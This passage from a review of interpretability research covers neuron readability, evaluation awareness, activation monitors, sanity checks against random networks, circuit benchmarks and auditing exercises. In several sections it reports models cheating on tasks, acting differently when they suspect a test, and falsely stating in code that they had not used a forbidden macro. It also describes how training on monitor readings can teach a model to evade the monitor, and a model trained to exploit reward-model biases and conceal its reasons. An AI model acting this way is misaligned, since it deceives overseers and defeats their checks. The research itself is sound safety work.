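Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who work with Cammarata at the AI start-up Goodfire, tested more of the argument in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLPs into many small ones called experts and uses only some of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers checked whether the description predicted the neuron's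 behaviour.

Given a description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because even a vague description such as "American places" would separate passages that activate a Colorado neuron from most random text. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions also let a model write texts that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but Tigges and colleagues accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

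### What a neuron adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) suggest that earlier work was wrong to focus on a neuron's input rather than its output. They start from the fact that an MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. This vector is part of the weights, so it doesn't depend on which texts a researcher chooses.

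One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to text about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". An automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. The vector a neuron adds also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

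*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested whether neurons are useful for detecting harmful text and steering the model. A Claude agent or a similarity search picked neurons using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and Jacobian lens readings of their output vectors. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering by adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream worked about as well as trained methods.

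Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model. Shone and Dunlap looked inside models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. But these successes are mostly practical, and a neuron that can steer a behaviour may not be what usually causes it in the model.

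### Replies to the neuron argument

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks both sides may be right about different parts of the network. The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, so features probably overlap there. In the neurons, overlap would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saved. If so, even researchers who could read the neurons would still need a way to separate the features in the residual stream.

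*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) questions whether the result from one Goodfire model holds more widely. The group measured how many neurons per token each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose because larger models have many more neurons.

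| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Goodfire's figure also left out one expert that the model uses for every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the share of neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%, or 12% when they ranked all the neurons together. inneratom-ai hasn't yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate, which concerns what neurons mean rather than how many are active.

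These counts show why readable neurons don't amount to an explanation of complex behaviour. If each of 286,000 neurons had a perfect ten-word label, the list for a single token would run to nearly three million words and still wouldn't explain how the neurons work together. A particular behaviour may need far fewer neurons. inneratom-ai credit the research organisation Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both small and faithful. Researchers still have to find the circuit, though, and all the difficulties with redundancy and compensation apply.

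Replying in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that researchers took up this kind of interpretability to explain and predict unexpected behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. A label based on ordinary text may not help much in those situations. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott give an example in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Researchers studying the language model BERT found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different set of texts.

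### Why two laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and their colleagues wrote that they were disappointed by the progress of such work, including their own. Sparse autoencoders still left a large error that showed no signs of going away, and self-repair made the results of interventions hard to interpret. Newer models also take many steps and use outside tools, so there is much more to explain than a single prediction. The team saw no signs that models built to be interpretable would become cheap enough at the largest scale.

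The team had spent much of 2024 trying to get better reconstructions from SAEs with fewer active features. They later thought they had learned little from the first half of that year, because nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be for the method to become useful. They now try simple methods first and judge every method by its results on practical tasks. The main example in Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* comes from Anthropic, whose researchers changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in alignment tests by subtracting a direction computed from one pair of prompts. Nanda thinks years of work on near-complete understanding contributed nothing to this result.

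The team doesn't claim that full reverse engineering is impossible, and calls it one bet among several. Their reasoning assumes that research should pay off within about ten years. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic objected that such planning discourages major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Gao argues that someone who fixes a program by flipping settings until it works can't tell when the fix will stop working, and that the same may be true of a safety method that nobody understands.

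Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change in December 2026, for partly different reasons. Lindsey writes that the team's main goal had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now prioritizes work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and describing models at other levels of detail. Part of the reason is that investigators need to find out why Anthropic's models and others have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable record. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

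Goodfire's results came out shortly before Anthropic's announcement, and they weaken only some of the reasons for these changes. Researchers may need SAEs less if neurons are readable, but self-repair, long chains of actions and the shortage of time remain just as much of a problem.

### Whether a huge model has a short description

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that the original goal ever made sense. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind, perhaps a kilobyte. An explanation short enough to keep in mind would have to be a billion times smaller than the model. If it captured everything the model does, they argue, engineers could probably use it to build a far smaller model. They cite Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if people could use simple rules to determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been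 solved long ago.

An explanation shorter than the model itself has to leave something out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to omit the unusual cases. Much of a model's size goes into handling these cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying larger patterns of activity instead, as meteorologists predict the weather without tracking every molecule.

The modular addition network fits this argument. Its algorithm takes three lines to explain, and one line of ordinary code can replace the whole network. Nobody knows of a comparably short program that can do what a language model does. Some of what a language model has learned, like the names of thousands of towns, can't be shortened much.

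Nobody needs the whole explanation of a neural network at once. To understand why a model named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, a researcher needs to know about the intermediate step of identifying Texas, but not how the model conjugates French verbs. The full explanation could therefore be very long and still be useful, as long as people or AI agents could find the relevant parts.

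A commenter on Gao's essay sees a gap in this answer. To be certain that the relevant pages are complete, the researcher has to know that nothing elsewhere in the model would change the conclusion, which again requires knowing the whole model. The commenter once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but now thinks self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer make even those difficult.

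The objection is therefore strong against any claim to a complete account that one person can grasp, and against any promise that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. It is much weaker when investigators want to know what caused a particular action. They can find a main cause without listing every other one, then test it by predicting how the model will behave when they change the prompt or the activations. These tests can include the unusual cases that a short explanation is most likely to get wrong.

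## Models that notice or adapt to being observed

When an investigator tests an explanation by changing the prompt, the model may recognise the test. Suppose a company places a model in an invented office to see whether it would blackmail an engineer. If the model notices that the details are invented and behaves better as a result, the test doesn't reliably show what it would do in a real office. Recording the model's activations can't cause this observer effect, because the effect depends entirely on what the model processes.

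A model may have learned from its training text that developers read activations, and it may be more careful as a result. But that knowledge is in the weights whether or not anyone is recording, so switching on a recorder makes no difference. A monitor that interrupts an answer, however, can affect the model, which may process the interruption as part of the text if the conversation continues. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that telling the model a monitor would read its written reasoning could make it write less. The information in the prompt caused this, and would have had the same effect with no monitor running.

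### Looking for awareness inside the model

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, and researchers can count these statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't mention, using natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate activations into text. In one run of their blackmail test, the model learns that the engineer who is going to retire it is having an affair. It decides against blackmail and never mentions a test in its reasoning, but an NLA description of its activations includes the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

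For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and generated a description of the activation at each one. A language model then judged whether each description referred to a test or benchmark, and the researchers counted a transcript as aware if the language model flagged at least one description. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

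Anthropic reports signs that the model was aware of being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, and on 26% of problems in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The rate was under 1% in real claude.ai conversations from users who had let Anthropic train on their data. It was 4% (2 of 50) in Anthropic's own coding sessions, and both of those conversations were about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated this 4% as a rough noise level. Of their 16 evaluations, 10 had rates above 5%, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.

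Test transcripts also differ from ordinary ones in subject and format, which could explain part of the gap. The model that writes the descriptions could in principle infer more than the activation contains. For example, it might infer from traces of a multiple-choice chemistry question that the question came from a benchmark, even if the original model had not made that connection.

A better comparison keeps the task the same. The researchers had Claude rewrite the user prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. One exam question about identifying a compound became a message from someone who had just made it in a lab and wanted to know which of four candidates it was. Measured awareness was equal or lower with the rewritten prompts on all eleven, although several differences were within the noise. The rewrites also removed the exam format, so this test can't fully separate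 suspicion of being tested from recognition of an exam question.

The researchers also changed the activations directly. They subtracted the activations for a matching control prompt from those for a prompt stating that the model was being tested, which gave them a direction to add or subtract at every layer. They scaled it to a tenth of the average size of a middle-layer activation. On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it, even where the model never mentioned a test. This shows that the NLA responds to the direction, but the direction might represent the topic of testing rather than a belief that the model is currently being tested. The two coding sessions about designing evaluations show how easily the topic can be mistaken for the belief.

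### Why there is no right answer to compare with

Researchers have no prompt for which they independently know how strongly a model suspects a test, so they cannot check a measure of that suspicion the way a thermometer maker checks a new instrument in melting ice. They know whether the situation is a test, but not whether the model represented it as one.

Asking a model afterwards whether it suspected it was being observed is unreliable. The question may lead it to combine clues that it had not combined when it answered, and it may not report its suspicions honestly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that NLAs are less prone to combining clues in this way because they receive a single activation rather than the whole conversation.

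The measured rates also depend on the rule for counting. Suppose an NLA wrongly mentions a test at one token in a thousand. With 50 independent tokens per transcript, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. If real awareness is visible at 1% of tokens, a sample of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time.

On the blackmail test, the NLA method found less awareness of being tested than the model had openly stated. The statements took up a small part of responses that were thousands of tokens long, so random sampling of tokens often missed them. But sampling can't fully explain the gap, because even tokens next to a statement gave descriptions without any sign of awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

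### The system cards of late 2026

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document Anthropic published with the model to describe its tests and results. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A transcript scores 6 or more only if the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice. If the model represents the situation as a test but the readings don't connect this to anything it does, the transcript scores at most 5.

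| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

*Evaluation Awareness* summarises an earlier figure from the Claude Mythos Preview model card, where internal evidence suggested in about 29% of transcripts that the model privately considered it might be in a test. The figure isn't comparable with those in the table because it counts this suspicion whether or not it affected a choice.

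cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 card offers little or no estimate of how awareness changes behaviour, in either direction or size. A model that suspects a test might behave more carefully than usual, in which case the audit would underestimate the danger. It might also treat the scenario as fiction and take risks it would otherwise avoid. Connecting a reading to a choice is also a causal claim, which a reading alone can't establish. Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model fully met this standard, it could recognise every test without making the results less useful.

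Researchers can estimate the effect by changing the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to the start of a task on which models often cheated, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. It covers one environment, and telling a model about a test isn't the same as letting it form its own suspicion. Fable 5.2 might also have taken the sentence as a hint to follow the rules. Still, the result suggests that behaviour on this kind of test can become much more sensitive to such information from one model to the next.

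OpenAI studies a wider category that it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it has been given. The GPT-6 Astra card covers only the metagaming that the model writes down, such as reasoning about how it will be graded. In the card, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests show, and that finding no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

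OpenAI released the next card, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, highlights that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and expects future Astra models to be aware of being tested in every evaluation unless OpenAI changes course. Two models are weak evidence of a trend. But if this happened, researchers would have no unaware test runs to compare with aware ones, so they could no longer estimate the effect of awareness that way.

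### Asking a model about an injected concept

Researchers can try to suppress evaluation awareness, which was the aim of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment that *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents as an example to follow. Anthropic did the same with Opus 4.6. On the three alignment evaluations where Opus 4.6 had shown appreciable awareness, subtracting more of the testing direction steadily reduced awareness, both as measured by NLAs and as expressed in the model's output. Researchers who interpret the resulting behaviour as natural assume that the model doesn't detect the subtraction.

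*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, tests whether models can notice changes to their own activations. Lindsey first finds a direction for a concept, for example by taking the activations for one word and subtracting the average for many others. The model is then told that researchers may insert a thought into its activations, and asked whether it notices one. The direction is added in some runs and nothing is added in others. A report of an inserted thought counts as a detection if it names the right concept, and as a false alarm if nothing was added.

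Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models in the study, detected about 20% of injections at the most favourable layer and strength, and it rarely reported an injection when there was none. Its reports were therefore informative, even though it missed most injections. For example, if a model reports an injection in 20% of runs with one and 1% of runs without, a report is 20 times as likely when something has been injected.

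One objection is that adding a direction for "ocean" makes the model more likely to write "ocean", whether or not it has noticed anything. Naming the concept is therefore weak evidence unless the model can also reliably tell whether there was an injection at all. Another objection is that the injection might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, which researchers can check by asking unrelated questions whose answer is "no" while the same injection is active. A third objection is that the prompt tells the model an injection is possible, and the model might do much worse without being told.

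Even a correct report needn't involve anything like human introspection. The model might only detect that some activations are unusual and then name the concept they make more likely. This distinction matters little to a researcher who is changing activations, because either way the intervention has given the model information that wasn't in the prompt. Subtracting the direction that represents being tested could itself make the situation seem abnormal to the model.

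If a model doesn't report a change, that doesn't show that it failed to detect it, because the model didn't report most injections even when asked directly. A useful control is to add a random direction of the same size and compare the behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in their experiment on rewards for even numbers, and found that the edited direction changed the answers more than a random one did. This control helps separate the effect of a particular concept from the effect of disturbing the model at all, but a model could still react to the concept as something out of place.

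### When readings are used in training

Passively reading a model's activations doesn't change the run being recorded, but it can change the next version of the model. If developers reward the model for activations that look harmless to a monitor, they are partly training it to pass the monitor's checks.

Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 task attempts, and a monitor catches 90 of the cheats with no false alarms. If the developers discard those 90 attempts and train on the other 910, the share of training examples that contain cheating falls from 10% to 1.1%. But the monitor missed all ten of the remaining cheats, so it would flag nothing in this training set. Over many rounds of filtering and training, a clean reading from the monitor becomes weaker evidence that the model is honest.

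Penalising the model directly creates the same pressure. The model can learn to cheat less, or to keep cheating in ways that look different to the monitor. It is more likely to cheat less if the monitor catches nearly all cheating and training keeps the model close to its starting point.

The loss would be serious because developers increasingly need to detect reasoning that doesn't appear in a model's written output. When Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a training task, it used one and added a variable to its code stating that it hadn't. NLA descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about how to mislead a grader, although its written output contained none of this. If training penalised such descriptions, the model might stop trying to mislead graders, or it might continue while its activations no longer produced the descriptions. In the second case, investigators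 would lose the evidence that revealed the problem.

A monitoring signal can also become less reliable when nobody trains on it directly. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's ability to control its written reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, even though OpenAI is fairly confident that it applied no significant direct pressure to that reasoning. It names activation monitoring as one possible alternative to reading the model's reasoning.

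Developers can still act on interpretability findings without rewarding the model when the tool shows fewer problems. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five transcripts, NLA descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it. In one, references to Russian appeared before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples. Correcting those examples would address the cause without using the NLA's output in the training objective.

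The risk that a model becomes fitted to a monitor's mistakes also depends on how much feedback the monitor provides. Choosing one of eight finished models by a monitor's score passes at most three bits of information from the monitor to the choice, because 2³ = 8. Giving a yes-or-no verdict on each of a million training attempts could pass up to a million bits. Using a monitor for only a few decisions, such as whether to release a model, therefore leaves much less room for this fitting. Some risk remains, because a company that keeps retraining until the reading looks clean is also selecting for clean readings. The company can keep a second monitor out of all these decisions as a check, but this helps only if the second monitor can detect problems the first one misses.

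## Testing the methods against known answers and random networks

Nobody has a correct explanation of a large language model to check an interpretability method against. Researchers can instead test the method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing for the method to find, on a network whose mechanism they built themselves, or on a practical problem whose answer they know.

### The dead salmon

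In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The mistake was to test each of the thousands of small volumes in the scan without correcting for the number of tests. If noise passes each test 5% of the time, about 500 of 10,000 volumes will pass by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

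*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from AI. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove a decision, can still look plausible after researchers randomise the model's weights. Researchers have also found explanations for random networks using causal methods. Méloux and colleagues did so through exhaustive searches, and Sutter and colleagues by training flexible maps.

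The paper adds a small demonstration using BERT, a 2018 language model, with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some combinations of activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Like the salmon's correlations, these would probably disappear after a correction for multiple tests. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because "excellent" and "awful" are different tokens. Even random layers give them different activations, and a probe can learn which activations go with positive reviews.

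Guessing is therefore the wrong baseline for a probe. The paper proposes running the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)

If none of 100 random copies matches the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If nine match it, p is 10/101, or about 0.1, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

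On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the 100 random copies. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its advantage grew in later layers and a larger sample might confirm it. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. A probe can score well using word identity alone, an effect that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure in a different way.

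A third test used probes on Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random copies kept the trained model's token table and randomised only the layers. A probe on the table alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones. Some of the location information that earlier researchers had found in such models is therefore present before the first layer runs, but the trained layers add to it. Randomising the whole network would instead have tested whether training contributed anything at all.

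### Explanations as estimates

More broadly, the paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher first states which questions the explanation must answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed and how to measure error. For a circuit, the questions might be what the network outputs under certain ablations, the allowed explanations would be subsets of the network's components, and the error would be the difference between the circuit's outputs and the network's. The researcher then reports the remaining error, how much the result varies between runs, which other explanations fit equally well and which random alternatives the result outperforms.

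Testing a method against random networks needn't take much computation. Twenty random copies are enough to reach p = 1/21, or 0.048, and some alternatives, such as randomly rotating one layer's activations, take a single run. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. It also concedes that researchers could still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, although readers would at least see which questions they chose.

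The paper argues against the objection that better methods would make all this unnecessary, because many of the improvements so far, such as limits on a probe's capacity, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. A more serious limit is that a probe's doing better on a trained network than on a random one shows only that training made a difference, not that the network uses what the probe detects. The paper also acknowledges that random copies don't solve the problem of identifiability.

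### What a random network contains

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised copies. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activated the feature. In the largest model, the trained and random versions got similar scores. When the researchers fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token, the scores fell almost to chance.

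These features may come from the text rather than from the SAEs, because random layers can preserve structure in their input. Suppose an activation is 3d₁ + 2d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the directions of two features of the text. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives 3(Wd₁) + 2(Wd₂), which contains the same two features at the same strengths along new directions. An SAE may be able to recover them, and the description "active on the word *river*" will then be true. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random layers can strengthen such structure, though they don't know which effect explains their main result.

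The features did differ in a way the scores didn't capture. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts, while features in the random copies mostly responded to only one or a few. Other comparisons have separated trained and random networks more clearly. Trained and random versions of Anthropic's one-layer model and the smallest Pythia models received different scores, and SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found something the network learned.

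In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In their main comparison, each feature's direction was set at random and had to stay close to that direction during training. These restricted SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones on how well language models could describe their features (0.87 against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs), on detecting concepts with single features (0.69 against 0.72) and on targeted edits of facts (0.73 against 0.72).

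The rule that kept directions "close" to their random start was loose, however. It required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which allows a turn of up to 37 degrees. A direction can then be 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction learned in training, so the SAE can still learn a lot. SAEs whose directions couldn't move at all did worse on some tests. They explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE and 79% for the looser version, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on factual edits. But even these could match an ordinary SAE at detecting concepts with one feature (both scored 0.70 in one comparison). With more than 70,000 features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the single-feature test, but weaker evidence that SAEs learn little.

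### Networks with a planted circuit

A method can pass every comparison with random networks and still give the wrong explanation, so researchers also need networks whose mechanism they know. They can make these with Tracr, which compiles short programs into the weights of a transformer. The compiled networks are sparse and don't look much like trained ones.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore train more realistic networks to contain a chosen circuit. They assign each step of an algorithm to a component of the network. During training, they copy a component's activation from one run to another and adjust the weights until the output matches what the algorithm would give if that step's value were swapped in the same way. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead leaves the weights fixed and looks for a direction that already behaves this way. The stricter version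 of the training in *InterpBench* also teaches the network to keep components outside the circuit from affecting the output.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a network with a planted circuit for completing sentences about Mary and John. Each method ranks the network's connections by importance. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random one from outside it, so guessing should give 0.5.

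No such answer key exists for ordinary models, so there the benchmark asks whether the circuit behaves like the full model. It calculates

faithfulness = (circuit's lead − empty circuit's lead) / (full model's lead − empty circuit's lead)

where the lead is the right answer's score minus the wrong one's. If the leads are 2 for the circuit, −1 with everything ablated and 3 for the full model, faithfulness is 3/4. The benchmark then averages the gap between faithfulness and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is the best result.

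| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Estimated patching, mean values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Estimated patching, values from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
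| More careful estimate, values from another prompt | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The estimated methods use gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes, so they don't need a separate run for each connection. The information flow routes method involves no intervention. It counts a connection as important if one component's output closely resembles the next one's input.

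The table gives little reason to expect a method that succeeds on the planted circuit to succeed on language models too. Patching each connection separately has the best score on GPT-2 but the worst on the planted circuit, where it tends to rank the real connections below the others. Information flow routes do reasonably well on the planted circuit but no better than a random ranking on Gemma and Llama. Only the more careful estimate does well on all of them. Small differences in the planted-circuit column mean little, because that column comes from a single network and the random ranking scored 0.44 by chance, instead of the expected 0.5.

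Part of the disagreement comes from the test on ordinary models, which replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from another prompt. Mueller and colleagues point out that this favours methods that use the same replacement when searching for the circuit. Replacing activations with their mean values is slightly better at finding the planted connections than using activations from another prompt, but it looks about ten times worse on GPT-2. They also suggest that patching each connection did poorly because it was so slow that they had to use fewer examples, and because it misses connections that matter only in combination.

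Gupta and colleagues' training removes the influence of everything outside the circuit, so their networks also lack a difficulty of ordinary ones, where a backup head outside the circuit can take over. Liu and Chen plant pathways in a pretrained model and leave its own mechanisms in place, which keeps this difficulty, but they then know only the part they added.

In a later contest on the same benchmark, three teams submitted eight new ways of finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining several rankings and discarding connections with inconsistent effects worked especially well. Some tasks left little room for improvement. On GPT-2, the best new methods reached 0.02, which patching each connection had already achieved. On a second score, which measures only how strongly circuits favour the right answer, a combined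 method reached 2.43 on GPT-2, compared with 2.30 for patching each connection. This score can exceed 1 because circuits can leave out heads that work against the right answer.

None of the new methods has a score on the planted circuit, so the contest doesn't show whether they are better at finding real connections. In a separate track on locating variables, one team made large gains with non-linear maps. Such gains warrant caution because Sutter and colleagues showed that flexible maps can fit almost any algorithm. For the sentences about Mary and John, the benchmark's hidden test set at least uses names that don't appear in the public data.

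### Artificial features

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding up about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, each with exactly 3,200 features. Three explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. One of these, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth kind, TopK, found 99.9% of the true directions.

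The researchers then made some features much rarer than others, as in real models. All four kinds of SAE now explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%. The features they found were almost all common ones. Safety researchers often look for something rare, such as a plan to deceive, and this experiment shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has a feature for it.

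The artificial features were all independent, unlike real ones. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides larger artificial data sets in which some features are correlated and some are special cases of others. The researchers describe their benchmark as a lower bound. Its features are directions by construction, so an SAE that can't find them is unlikely to work on a real model, but one that finds them may still fail there because real features may take other forms.

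Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used the artificial data to test SAEBench, the standard set of measures for comparing SAEs. Two of these measures assess how a probe changes when the SAE features most relevant to it are removed. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. When many features were removed, one of the scores also fell as the SAE's features came closer to the true features of the artificial data.

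Other measures were too noisy to compare similar designs. The average score on one was 0.094, but two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 to be reliably distinguished by a single run of each. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish four similar SAE designs more reliably than chance, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. On nine measures, when the same four designs were trained three times, a different design scored best each time. Some reported improvements in SAE design may therefore be due to luck. The most reliable measure of concept detection used 113 data sets, while the older version used five.

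### Practical tasks

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs didn't help much in detecting harmful requests, a task for which it may not matter to a company whether an SAE has found the network's own features. A plain linear probe on the activations detected harmful intent almost perfectly, including in unfamiliar kinds of prompts, while probes limited to a few SAE features did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar ones. Kantamneni and colleagues, whose work supplied the 113 data sets, also tested SAEs where they might have an advantage, such as when data were scarce or labels were wrong. SAEs sometimes did better on individual data sets but gave no consistent benefit over simpler methods.

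Mueller and colleagues tried to change a model's answers to school science questions by swapping the part of its activations that represents the answer. In Gemma-2 2B, averaged across layers, this had the predicted effect 88% of the time with directions from DAS, 82% with selected neurons and 70% with selected SAE features. The figures for Llama-3.1 8B were 88%, 85% and 74%. DAS has an advantage because it trains directions for this purpose, and it can succeed by putting the model into unnatural states. Comparing neurons with SAE features is fairer because the researchers selected both in the same way.

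These results don't rule out that SAEs are useful when nobody knows what to look for, and auditing exercises test that case.

### Finding a planted flaw

In an auditing exercise, one team deliberately trains a flaw into a model and a separate investigator tries to find it. The best-studied case is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Its training texts included documents about an invented Oxford study that supposedly found 52 biases in all reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal why it behaved that way.

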